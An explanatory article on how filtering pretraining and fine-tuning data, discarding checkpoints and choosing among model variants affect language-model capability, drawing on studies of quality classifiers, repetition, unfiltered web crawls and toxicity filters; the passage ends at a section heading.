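# Costs to capability from filtering training data, checkpoints and model variants

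## What developers discard and how the cost is measured

Data filtering means choosing which of the available examples a machine-learning model will train on and discarding the rest. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often discard most of the data they collect. They also reject answers that a model produces during training, saved copies of the model from other points in its training, and whole trained models that they decide not to release. Any of these choices can make the finished model less capable, more capable, or better at one subject and worse at another.

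A *filter* is a rule or classifier that separates the items developers keep from those they discard, and the *pool* is everything available before filtering. The *capability cost* of a filter is the drop in wanted performance it causes, compared with an otherwise identical run that discards nothing. Developers apply some filters to make a model weak in a particular subject, such as the making of biological weapons. That subject is the *forget domain*, and everything on which they want performance to stay the same is the *retain domain*. Worse performance in the forget domain is the filter's intended effect, so only a loss in the retain domain counts as a cost.

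### From web crawl to released model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The usual measure of progress is *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts held-out text (text it did not train on). For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives three bits.

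Training begins with pretraining, in which the model starts from random weights and learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe this stage in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed 84.6% of them by discarding pages from spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, text full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. Deleting copies and near-copies then reduced the remaining 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. This second step probably removed little knowledge, since one version of each text was kept.

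A classifier then scored every remaining document for quality, and the team used each document's topic and score to decide how often the model would see it. In one illustrative setting, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are removed and the highest-scoring 5% appear seven times. An *epoch* is one full pass of training over a dataset, so the best text in this setting gets several epochs and the worst gets none. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training run, roughly one in eighty of those collected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge among the other reasons some developers remove data.

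Many developers now end pretraining with a shorter stage, often called midtraining, that uses more strictly filtered data. Ettinger and colleagues chose 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2.19 trillion, less than 5%, and took general web text only from the top tenth by quality score. They also removed documents that overlapped with their own test questions, since a model trained on those questions will score too well on them. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a similar tightening within pretraining itself, where the filter on one collection of web text first keeps the best 33% and later only the best 10%.

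The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on example requests paired with good responses. These datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, but the rejection rates can be just as high. *CM2* (2026), a project on training models to use software tools, began with 310,000 machine-written dialogues. Format checks reduced them to 280,000, and a check by another model, GPT-5, for errors of meaning and reasoning left 30,000. The fine-tuning filters in Naver's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reject code that does not compile, answers in a different language from the question, and responses that a judging model rates poorly for helpfulness or safety.

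In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also choose the tasks. CM2, for example, left the simpler dialogues out of this stage. In a related practice, developers collect many attempts and fine-tune the model only on the successful ones, which discards any sound reasoning in the failed ones.

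During training, developers regularly save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's current weights. They discard most of these, sometimes because a run has gone wrong. The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that sudden jumps in the loss repeatedly interrupted the pretraining of its largest model. The team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it went back further, once by 4,217 steps, and discarded the training in between. Developers also use test scores to choose among checkpoints from runs that went well, or stop a run early when the scores stop improving.

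A *model variant* is one of several separately trained or fine-tuned candidates for the same role. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned candidates for their larger model at four learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each update, and evaluated the results. Developers can sometimes average the weights of two candidates instead of choosing between them, as the same team did with two parallel midtraining runs. When they do choose, they usually rely on tests of ability, but they may also reject a variant that fails an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

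### What a filter gets wrong

Two numbers describe the errors of a filter that targets a particular kind of material. *Precision* is the share of discarded items that are unwanted, and *recall* is the share of unwanted items that the filter discards. For example, if a filter discards 100 documents from a pool of 1,000, including 45 of the 50 unwanted ones, its precision is 45% and its recall is 90%.

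| | Unwanted | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Kept | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The filter catches 45 of the 50 unwanted documents, so its recall is 90%. It removes 100 documents in total, so its precision is 45%, and the other 55 documents it removes are harmless. A stricter threshold would keep some of those 55 but also let more unwanted documents through. Ettinger and colleagues faced this trade-off when they removed test questions from their training data, and they chose a threshold by reading many examples of what it caught.

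Precision also depends on how rare the unwanted material is. Suppose the 50 unwanted documents were in a pool of 10,000 and the filter made mistakes at the same rate. It would still catch 45 of them, but it would also discard about 576 harmless documents, and precision would fall to roughly 7%. The material developers most want to remove is often rare, so a filter that looks accurate on a balanced test set can discard many harmless documents for each unwanted one it catches in the real pool.

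### How discarding hurts and how it helps

The most obvious way filtering can reduce capability is by leaving less text to train on. A model trained on less text is exposed to fewer facts and fewer ways of expressing them. If developers fill the gap by repeating the remaining text, the model learns less from each repetition than from the one before. The size of the effect depends on how much text remains. A developer who discards half of a pool ten times larger than the training run needs may lose nothing.

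A filter can also remove related knowledge. The 55 harmless documents in the example are unlikely to be a random sample of the 950, because a filter tends to remove the ones that most resemble the unwanted kind. A filter for dangerous biology will tend to remove ordinary biology before unrelated material such as cookery. Even perfect precision would not entirely prevent this loss, since a document that belongs in the forget domain may also contain chemistry or statistics that developers want the model to keep. The K2 team makes a similar point about machine-written solutions to mathematical problems. A solution that ends in a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so the team did not check the answers in most of its synthetic pretraining data. It removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops or text that breaks off.

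Developers cannot measure "good training text" directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a classifier score or a test result. The proxy differs from what they care about. The quality classifier of Ettinger and colleagues learned from examples that included instruction data, popular explanations and conversations with chatbots. Such a classifier could plausibly rank a clear answer to a question above a good short story. Every filter exerts *selection pressure*, meaning that it tends to favour whatever passes it, including traits that nobody intended to favour.

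The general worry is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

Unlike filtering training data, discarding checkpoints or variants happens after training, so it leaves the developer with fewer models to choose from. Suppose a developer has ten variants and a test rejects five. If passing the test is unrelated to capability, the most capable variant has a 50% chance of being rejected. That chance and the expected loss of capability are both lower if more capable variants are more likely to pass, and higher if they are less likely to pass.

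Filtering also has real benefits. Computation is limited, so training on spam leaves less of it for useful pages. Garbled text and mismatched answers add noise, which makes useful patterns slower to learn. Models also imitate their training data, so consistent errors in it, such as a false belief or a bad coding habit, can reappear in their output. A filter that removes such material may improve a model even though it leaves fewer distinct documents to train on. Developers therefore have to test most filters to find out whether they help or harm the model overall.

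### A fair comparison

To measure a filter's effect, developers train the same model twice, with and without the filter, and keep everything else the same, including the architecture, size, training schedule and tests. Comparing two finished products would not isolate the filter's effect, because they differ in many other ways. When Ettinger and colleagues assess a new source of data, they typically train briefly on 5 billion tokens of the source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compare the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Without that second run, they could mistake the benefit of further training for a benefit of the new data.

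A filter changes the amount of data, so the comparison cannot quite hold everything else fixed. If a filter discards 20 billion tokens from a pool of 100 billion, there are at least three ways to match the filtered and unfiltered runs.

| The runs match on | Without the filter | With the filter | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool, read once | 100 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens | The removed content and a shorter training run |
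| Training tokens | 100 billion tokens, 1 epoch | 100 billion tokens, 1.25 epochs | The removed content and some repetition |
| Total compute, if filtering costs as much as training on 5 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens, 1 epoch | 95 billion tokens, about 1.19 epochs | The removed content, some repetition and the price of the filter |

Matching on the pool suits a developer who has a fixed collection and will train on it once. It tends to make the filter look worse because the filtered model trains for less time. Matching on tokens removes that difference and is common. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, the filtered models trained for slightly more than one epoch to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered baseline. A developer can also replace the removed documents with new ones from elsewhere, but the experiment then measures the combined effect of removing some documents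 and adding others.

For a model of a given size, training on the same number of tokens takes roughly the same compute, so the last two rows differ only by the compute used for filtering. A simple classifier adds little. But when a developer generates four answers to every problem and keeps one, the kept answers may contain as many tokens as a baseline dataset while taking several times as much compute to produce.

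Whether a filter helps or hurts can depend on the size of the data pool relative to the training budget, so a result for one pool and budget may not hold for another. Suppose a strict filter keeps the best 10 billion tokens of a pool of 100 billion. With a budget of 10 billion training tokens, the filtered and unfiltered models both train only on fresh text, and the filtered model gets better text. With a budget of 100 billion, the filtered model sees its 10 billion tokens ten times, while the unfiltered model sees the whole pool once. Mediocre new text may then be more useful than excellent text repeated for the tenth time. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which concerns models that learn from images and their captions, gives a formula for this trade-off. The error after *n* samples is *a·n^b + d*, where *a* and *d* are positive constants and *b* is a negative exponent that measures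 how useful the data are. For a sample on its (*k*+1)th showing, the exponent becomes *b·(1/2)^(k/τ)*, so its usefulness halves after every *τ* repeats.

As a control, developers can discard 20 billion tokens at random and train a third model on the rest. The gap between that model and the filtered one reflects which documents were removed rather than how many.

Filtered and unfiltered models should be compared by their loss on the same held-out text. Loss on each model's own training data is not comparable, because a filter can leave text that is simply easier or harder to predict. The held-out text should not itself be filtered, or it will lack the kind of material whose removal may have reduced capability. Test scores can miss a real effect in small models, which often do no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. In their small experiments, Ettinger and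 colleagues instead measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, which changes well before the model starts to answer correctly.

Even a careful comparison between small models may not hold for a large one. The K2 team chose its data mixture by predicting scores at full scale. The mixture that did best in runs with 1.5 billion parameters (a model's individual weights) was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion.

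## Quality filters on web text

A quality filter is meant to keep well-written, informative pages and discard the rest. It doesn't target any subject for removal, so any ability it weakens is a loss. Developers adopted these filters because models trained on filtered text score better after the same amount of training. In more recent experiments with larger models and longer training, models trained on unfiltered text eventually score better.

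### From the crawl to a training set

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the usual starting point for open pretraining datasets. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project that compares ways of building such datasets, extracted text from everything the archive had collected before 2023. This produced a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which the project reduced with a series of rules and then a classifier. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) ran several of these steps separately on a random sample of the pool, which shows how much each one removes.

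The language rule uses fastText, a small, fast text classifier, to score how likely each page is to be English, and discards pages below a threshold. Used alone, it leaves 28.2% of the tokens. The repetition rule discards a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs of words are duplicates, since such pages tend to carry little information. Used alone, it leaves 45.3%. The stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with", so a page that is only a list of product names will usually fail. Used alone, it leaves 50.4%.

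These three rules and others like them produce a version of the RefinedWeb dataset that contains 13% of the sample. If the three rules acted independently, they alone would leave only about 6%. They leave more because many pages break several rules at once. A page in Korean, for example, fails both the language rule and the stop-word rule.

The last steps remove duplicates and apply a quality classifier. The DCLM team trained a fastText classifier to distinguish ordinary RefinedWeb pages from two sets of good examples: answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and responses. The team kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. The result, DCLM-Baseline, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the same procedure left 2.1% of the tokens.

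### What the classifier selects for

The classifier improves benchmark scores on average. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) compared models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One model was trained on RefinedWeb text, which had already passed rule-based filters, and another on the tenth of that text that a DCLM-style classifier rated highest, so the comparison measures only the effect of the classifier. The average score on ten standard tests was 63.3 without the classifier and 64.8 with it. More than half of the gain came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, where the score rose from 54.6 to 63.1. Scores on four of the ten tests fell slightly, including both tests of general factual recall.

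The benefit depends heavily on the examples that define quality, and a filter built around respectable text can be useless or harmful. In shorter runs, Mizrahi and colleagues built filters around different reference texts. Training on pages similar to DCLM's two sets of good examples gave an average score of 60.2, against 56.0 with no filter. Pages similar to Wikipedia gave 55.9, and pages similar to material from GitHub, a site for sharing software, gave 52.3.

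The usual explanation is that these classifiers work by finding web pages that resemble the good examples. Developers have too few of the examples themselves to train on, so they use the closest substitute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training models with 350 million parameters on filtered parts of RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. The study used several reference collections in turn to define quality, and always kept enough text to avoid repetition.

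Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter were finding text like the reference collection, the models should also have become better at predicting that collection. For most collections, the models' predictions improved only up to a point and then got worse. For two collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

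The reason lies in what a classifier learns when its task is to separate two collections. An ideal classifier ranks a document *x* by the ratio

*p*_reference(*x*) / *p*_crawl(*x*),

where each *p* is the probability of finding such a document in that collection. A high score can mean that the document is common in the reference collection, rare in the crawl, or both. Suppose step-by-step explanations make up 8% of the reference collection and 4% of the crawl, while worked science problems make up 1% and 0.05%. The ratios are 2 for explanations and 20 for science problems. A strict filter keeps the science problems and may discard every explanation, although explanations are eight times as common in the reference collection.

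Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as implicitly filtering the reference collection. To check, they split one collection into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also closest to the ARC-Easy questions in a numerical representation of meaning. So the filter shifts training toward the part of the reference collection least like ordinary web text, and that part happens to suit common benchmarks.

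Importance sampling, by contrast, tries to imitate the whole reference collection. The version in this study groups web pages into thousands of clusters and draws from each cluster in the proportion found in the reference collection. In the example above, it would supply eight explanations for every science problem. When the reference was a general collection of instructions, importance sampling led to better predictions of that collection, but the classifier led to better benchmark scores. When the reference was ARC-Easy, which was also the test, importance sampling did better on both measures because it selected training data that resembled the test.

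The team also tried to show that filtered text can beat the reference text even when there is plenty of both. They used the top 20% of the web pool as a new, very large reference collection and trained one model directly on it. They trained a second model on the top 1% of pages chosen by a classifier that used this collection as its reference. The first model reached 50.1% accuracy and the second reached 53.8%. Some of that gain may come from keeping 1% instead of 20%, since stricter filters usually raised accuracy in the other experiments.

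In the same study, one reference collection, OpenOrca, contained shorter documents than the web pool, and the classifier unintentionally learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Removing the short documents from the reference collection did not eliminate this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also chose shorter web documents as the contrasting examples.

The researchers also sorted web pages into separate bands by score, trained a model on each, and tested every model on every band. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than the model trained on that 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse than the top one.

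Benchmark scores are a risky guide to how strict a filter should be. Leo Gao reported in 2021 that aggressive quality filtering can reduce performance, and suggested Goodhart's law as the reason. Mizrahi and colleagues later tested this idea with a filter designed to target benchmarks. They ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten tests and kept the top 10%. The resulting model averaged 66.5 on those tests, compared with 64.8 for a model trained on data filtered with the DCLM classifier. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored 44.2 and the DCLM model scored 46.3.

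Narrower targets had larger side effects. In shorter runs, a model trained on text filtered only for MMLU scored 53.0 on that exam. A model trained on text filtered only for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, scored 27.7 on MMLU, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Both models had the same size, amount of training and pool of text. DCLM's own classifier is less extreme, but benchmarks shaped it too, because its developers tried several candidates for its good examples and chose among them by comparing benchmark results.

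### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Goyal and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that developers with more compute should filter less, based on evidence from models trained on images and captions. Mohri and colleagues asked whether language models trained with enough compute do best with no filtering.

Their comparison fixes only the original pool. Each dataset then gets whatever model size and training length suit it best. In symbols, they estimate

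*L\**(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of the loss after training on *D*,

where *D* is the dataset, *M* the number of parameters and *N* the number of training steps. This removes any advantage a filter has from making training more efficient. What remains is how much a model can learn from the text at all.

They drew 670 million tokens at random from the DCLM pool, applied the five filters described above, and trained models on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version. Models across the whole study ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they did separate runs at a wide range of training lengths and tuned weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training and limits memorisation.

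They measured loss on three other collections: cleaned English web text, educational web pages and machine-written texts. These are much tidier than the raw crawl and contain little of the messy text the filters remove, so testing on them should, if anything, favour the filters.

At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool had higher loss than those trained on data from any filter except DCLM-Baseline, and they seemed unlikely ever to catch up, even after 100 billion tokens of training. From 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered pool gave lower loss than all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37 nats per token (about 4.9 bits), came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the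 same pattern.

Repetition explains much of the reversal. A 10-billion-token training run passes over the unfiltered sample about 15 times and over the text left after DCLM-Baseline filtering about 710 times.

| Dataset | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left | Passes in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Stop-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
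| Repetition rule | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| Language rule | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million | 710 |

Mohri and colleagues repeated the test in the bottom row with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version had, because 14 million tokens is very little text for any language model. The unfiltered pool and the looser filters still performed better with a large enough model and enough training. The repeat gave the filter quite an advantage, since collecting that much DCLM-Baseline text would normally require a pool about seven times as large.

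The language rule removes nearly three quarters of the sample, and much of the removed text is in languages other than English. The experiment does not measure what a model loses in Korean or Spanish, for example, because all three test collections are essentially English. Even on English text, the unfiltered pool gave the best results, although it included the other languages.

### Why bad text does so little harm

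Mohri and colleagues deliberately added junk to training data to find out how much a model can tolerate. In one test, they used random sequences of 10,000 made-up words, each three to eight letters long. Small models did worse with this material in their training data, but the gap shrank as the models grew. In one case, adding an amount equal to 20% of the pool slightly improved the results. The researchers suggest that the junk may have discouraged memorisation, or that short "words" separated by spaces resemble real text enough to help.

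In the other test, they added new web documents with their words in random order. Shuffling preserves which words occur together, so "Paris" and "France" still appear in the same document even when the sentence connecting them is gone. With 330 million parameters and about 11 billion tokens of training, models given shuffled documents did better than models trained on the original pool alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool, the largest amount tested. Training with that amount had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, though the loss was still falling.

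Shuffling did hurt performance at the beginning of a document. The first word or two don't show whether the rest will be in order, so the model's predictions have to allow for both possibilities. When the researchers measured loss on the first token only, the advantage of the added documents disappeared. They do not expect larger models to avoid this problem, but few uses of a language model depend on its first-word predictions.

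Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured the effect of junk in a different way. They kept the size of the dataset fixed and damaged some of the documents in it by replacing half of their tokens with random ones. A small language model then made a single pass over 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens. They fitted the results to the formula

*L* = *A*/*N^α* + *B*/(*D^β Q^γ*) + *E*.

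Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *Q* is the share of documents that are undamaged. The other letters are constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data.

Subramanyam and colleagues stress that *γ* is well below 1, so loss rises slowly as quality falls. For language modelling, *γ* and *β* are both about 0.40, which means *D^β Q^γ* is close to (*DQ*)^0.4. A dataset of 10 billion tokens with half its documents damaged is then worth about as much as 5 billion clean tokens. The damaged documents taught the model almost nothing, but the only visible harm they did was to take the place of good ones. Removing them therefore helps a lot if a developer can replace them with clean text, but otherwise changes little except the length of training.

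Mohri and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why larger models cope better. They consider a very simple model, a single matrix that turns an input vector into an output vector. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input–output patterns it can hold. Suppose the data come from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn, and no task's inputs overlap with another's. The lowest average squared error that a matrix of rank *r* can reach is

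*σ*²_(*r*+1) + … + *σ*²_*ρ* + noise.

The values *σ*₁ ≥ … ≥ *σ*_*ρ* are the strengths of the *ρ* patterns in the data. A pattern is stronger if its task occurs more often. The matrix captures only the *r* strongest patterns. If *r* is at least *ρ*, it captures all of them, and only unpredictable noise remains.

A simple example has three tasks with separate outputs and strengths 3, 2 and 1, where the middle one is junk. A matrix of rank 2 uses half its capacity on the junk and misses the weakest useful task, which adds 1² = 1 to its squared error. Filtering out the junk would let the same matrix learn both useful tasks. A matrix of rank 3 learns all three tasks, so the filter would not improve it. This matches the experiments, in which junk hurt small models but large ones had enough capacity for it.

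The argument assumes a linear model and unlimited data, and it depends most on the assumption that inputs do not overlap. A model can learn to treat random strings separately because they look nothing like ordinary prose. But a page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France looks just like a page that names Paris, and the researchers expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if it sees enough pages with the error.

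They looked for signs of this problem by searching Common Crawl for rare keywords from MMLU questions, then used the language model GPT-5 mini to check whether each matching page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most matching pages did neither. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in the four subjects they report: world religions, astronomy, biology and medical genetics. They call this a very brief study.

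Their second theoretical model shows why such a ratio matters. It treats a large model's answer as a vote among similar training examples, so filtering helps only if it keeps correct examples at a higher rate than incorrect ones. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of the correct examples and 20% of the incorrect ones. If half of the relevant examples were correct, filtering raises that share from 50% to 75%. If 95% were correct, the share rises only to about 98%. When most of the relevant examples are already correct, even an accurate filter improves the share only slightly, and this one still removes 40% of the correct examples.

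### Repeating good text

A developer who filters strictly can make up for the lost tokens by repeating the remaining text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested whether this works at realistic levels of repetition. They compared up to ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text with a single pass over RefinedWeb text, which supplied ten times as many distinct tokens. With the same total amount of training, the repeated, strictly filtered text gave better results at several compute budgets spanning more than one order of magnitude.

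Fang and colleagues found that repeating heavily filtered text beat one pass over a larger, less filtered set only after they changed the training settings. In runs with 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion training tokens, models trained on one pass over DCLM-Baseline text averaged 0.550 on 22 tasks. Ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489 with the standard weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. Doubling the weight decay therefore recovered more than half of the loss from repetition. They suggest raising it roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes.

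Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that training on the same data for up to about four passes works almost as well as training on fresh data, and that further repetition helps less and less. Fang and colleagues found no sign that better text tolerates more repetition than worse text. Better text starts from a higher level, so it can lose more to repetition and still come out ahead. Repetition hurts a large model with few training tokens per parameter more than a small one trained for longer.

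These results seem to contradict those of Mohri and colleagues, but the difference may be due to how long each team trained on the less filtered data. Fang and colleagues made only one pass over RefinedWeb, while Mohri and colleagues trained on the unfiltered pool for as many passes as kept helping. Fang and colleagues did expect a few passes over RefinedWeb to beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline if data were much scarcer than compute.

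Their work also suggests that removing duplicates can lower capability. DCLM-Baseline contains many near-copies, because its makers looked for duplicates only within separate portions of the data. The researchers cut it down to 138 billion tokens in different ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. A random selection of documents gave an MMLU score of 42.2. Removing all duplicates before selecting at random gave 28.5, close to guessing. Pages that many sites copy tend to be better than average, and a random selection from the original data includes more of them. But keeping whole groups of copies together gave an even lower score, 25.1, because much of the training then repeated the same text.

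The best approach was to choose how many copies of each document to keep based on its quality. When there was plenty of text to choose from, keeping one copy of each top document worked best and raised the MMLU score to 46.0. In a second experiment, the team had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, including many duplicates, and it worked best to keep up to five copies of the best documents and progressively fewer of the others. Similarly, Ettinger and colleagues show a model the best web text up to seven times. Adjusting the number of copies is gentler than a strict cut-off because documents of middling quality can stay in the dataset but take up less of the training than excellent ones.

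### When filtering pays

The training needed before unfiltered text beats filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered crawl with RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For each pool, they found the point at which unfiltered text beat the best result RefinedWeb could produce with any amount of training. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion, so a 15-fold larger pool required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. On the largest pool, a model with 80 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text.

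Extending these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens gave a crossover near 10^30 FLOP. FLOP, or floating-point operations, count the arithmetic done in training, commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The predicted crossover is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that the researchers take as the best estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They also cite a forecast of runs with 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

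They reached that figure in two ways, by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and by assuming four passes over the pool. The agreement supports the figure less than it appears to, because the two assumptions imply very different models. At 10^30 FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on about 40 passes over the crawl, while four passes imply a model ten times larger. Both estimates also extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large.

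The experiments have other limits. They cover only dense models, which use every parameter for every prediction, while many recent models use only a fraction at a time. The researchers did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they did not follow the common practice of training on the best text at the end of pretraining. A small random sample also contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl. Newer crawls contain more machine-written text than this one, which ends before 2023, and nobody knows whether that will change the result.

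Evidence from larger runs points in the same direction, though less dramatically. Mizrahi and colleagues varied how much their benchmark-based filter kept and trained each model on fresh text without repetition. The best share was 3% at 10^20 FLOP and about 10% at 10^22, and they predict 30% at 10^23. Their fitted rule is

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *F* is the percentage of tokens to keep and *C* is the training compute in FLOP. Under this rule, a developer with 16 times the compute should keep twice as much text. Since no run repeated its data, repetition cannot explain the trend. Larger models seem to get more out of varied, imperfect text. The shift was much more gradual when the team kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer.

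Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the difference comes from Mizrahi and colleagues' use of extrapolation. Alternatively, their runs may have been too small to show the pattern. The largest training setup they describe, 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, takes about 10^21 FLOP, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that a strict filter was still best below that level.

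The results are consistent once compute and data are considered separately. Filtering improves capability when compute is scarce and the model cannot train on everything, but reduces it when data is scarce and the model has already trained on the good pages many times. Developers of large general models have mostly been short of compute rather than data. A training run of 15 trillion tokens, a typical size for a commercial model according to Mizrahi and colleagues, would cover only 6% of the DCLM pool. The same run on DCLM-Baseline would repeat the dataset about four times.

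When the pool of text is small, raw text can overtake filtered text with very little compute. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters did better after one pass over 670 million tokens of raw crawl than it ever could on the RefinedWeb version. That pass takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute in the largest runs.

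## Removing toxic text and other examples of unwanted behaviour

Some filters remove text because of the behaviour it contains, such as insults, threats or pornography. Developers hope that a model trained on less of this text will behave better. *Command A* (2025), the report on a language model for businesses, describes removing websites known for sexual content or the sexual exploitation of children, then using a classifier to remove low-quality text and further sexual material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes removing sexually explicit and similar content from pretraining data, and mentions plans for more specific filters for individual harms.

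These filters usually make a base model less toxic. The benefit to the finished model is less clear, because fine-tuning also changes how a model behaves and may work better on a model that was trained on examples of what it should avoid.

### What toxicity filters remove

Much of the research relies on Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used these scores to filter C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the filtered text. Discarding documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection. A threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%.

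The researchers then gave each model the openings of real web texts and generated 25 continuations of each. With harmless openings, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time, and the model with the strictest filter did so 17% of the time. With toxic openings, the rates were 87% and 41%. Human raters agreed that filtering reduced toxicity.

The strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents to achieve this. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so the classifier rated fewer than one in a hundred of the discarded documents as more likely than not to be toxic. Screening the unfiltered model's output worked better and required no loss of training data. The model generated up to four samples for each continuation and a second classifier chose an acceptable one, which reduced the rates to 5% for harmless openings and 31% for toxic ones.

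Toxicity filters make more mistakes on text by and about some groups than others. Words such as "gay" appear often in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as toxic. Classifiers also tend to give higher toxicity scores to African American English. Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity raised a model's loss, disproportionately on text by and about marginalised groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar harm from methods used after pretraining, and argues that such systems push people to change how they write or to hide their identity.

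Filtering with word lists causes cruder mistakes. The original C4 dataset excluded every page that contained any word from a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to lead to a page's removal than mentions of any other identity the paper checked.

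Filtering out toxic text also reduces general ability. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection that includes books, code and academic papers. They fine-tuned each model on question-answering tasks before testing it, which could have made up for the effects of filtering. Toxicity filters still reduced both performance and toxic output, while quality filters increased both.

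A likely explanation is that toxic text is often well written. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than less toxic ones. Books were the most toxic and most readable part of the Pile, and their text was high quality. A model may learn more from a novel with violent or obscene dialogue than from a polite product page.

### Adding toxic text back

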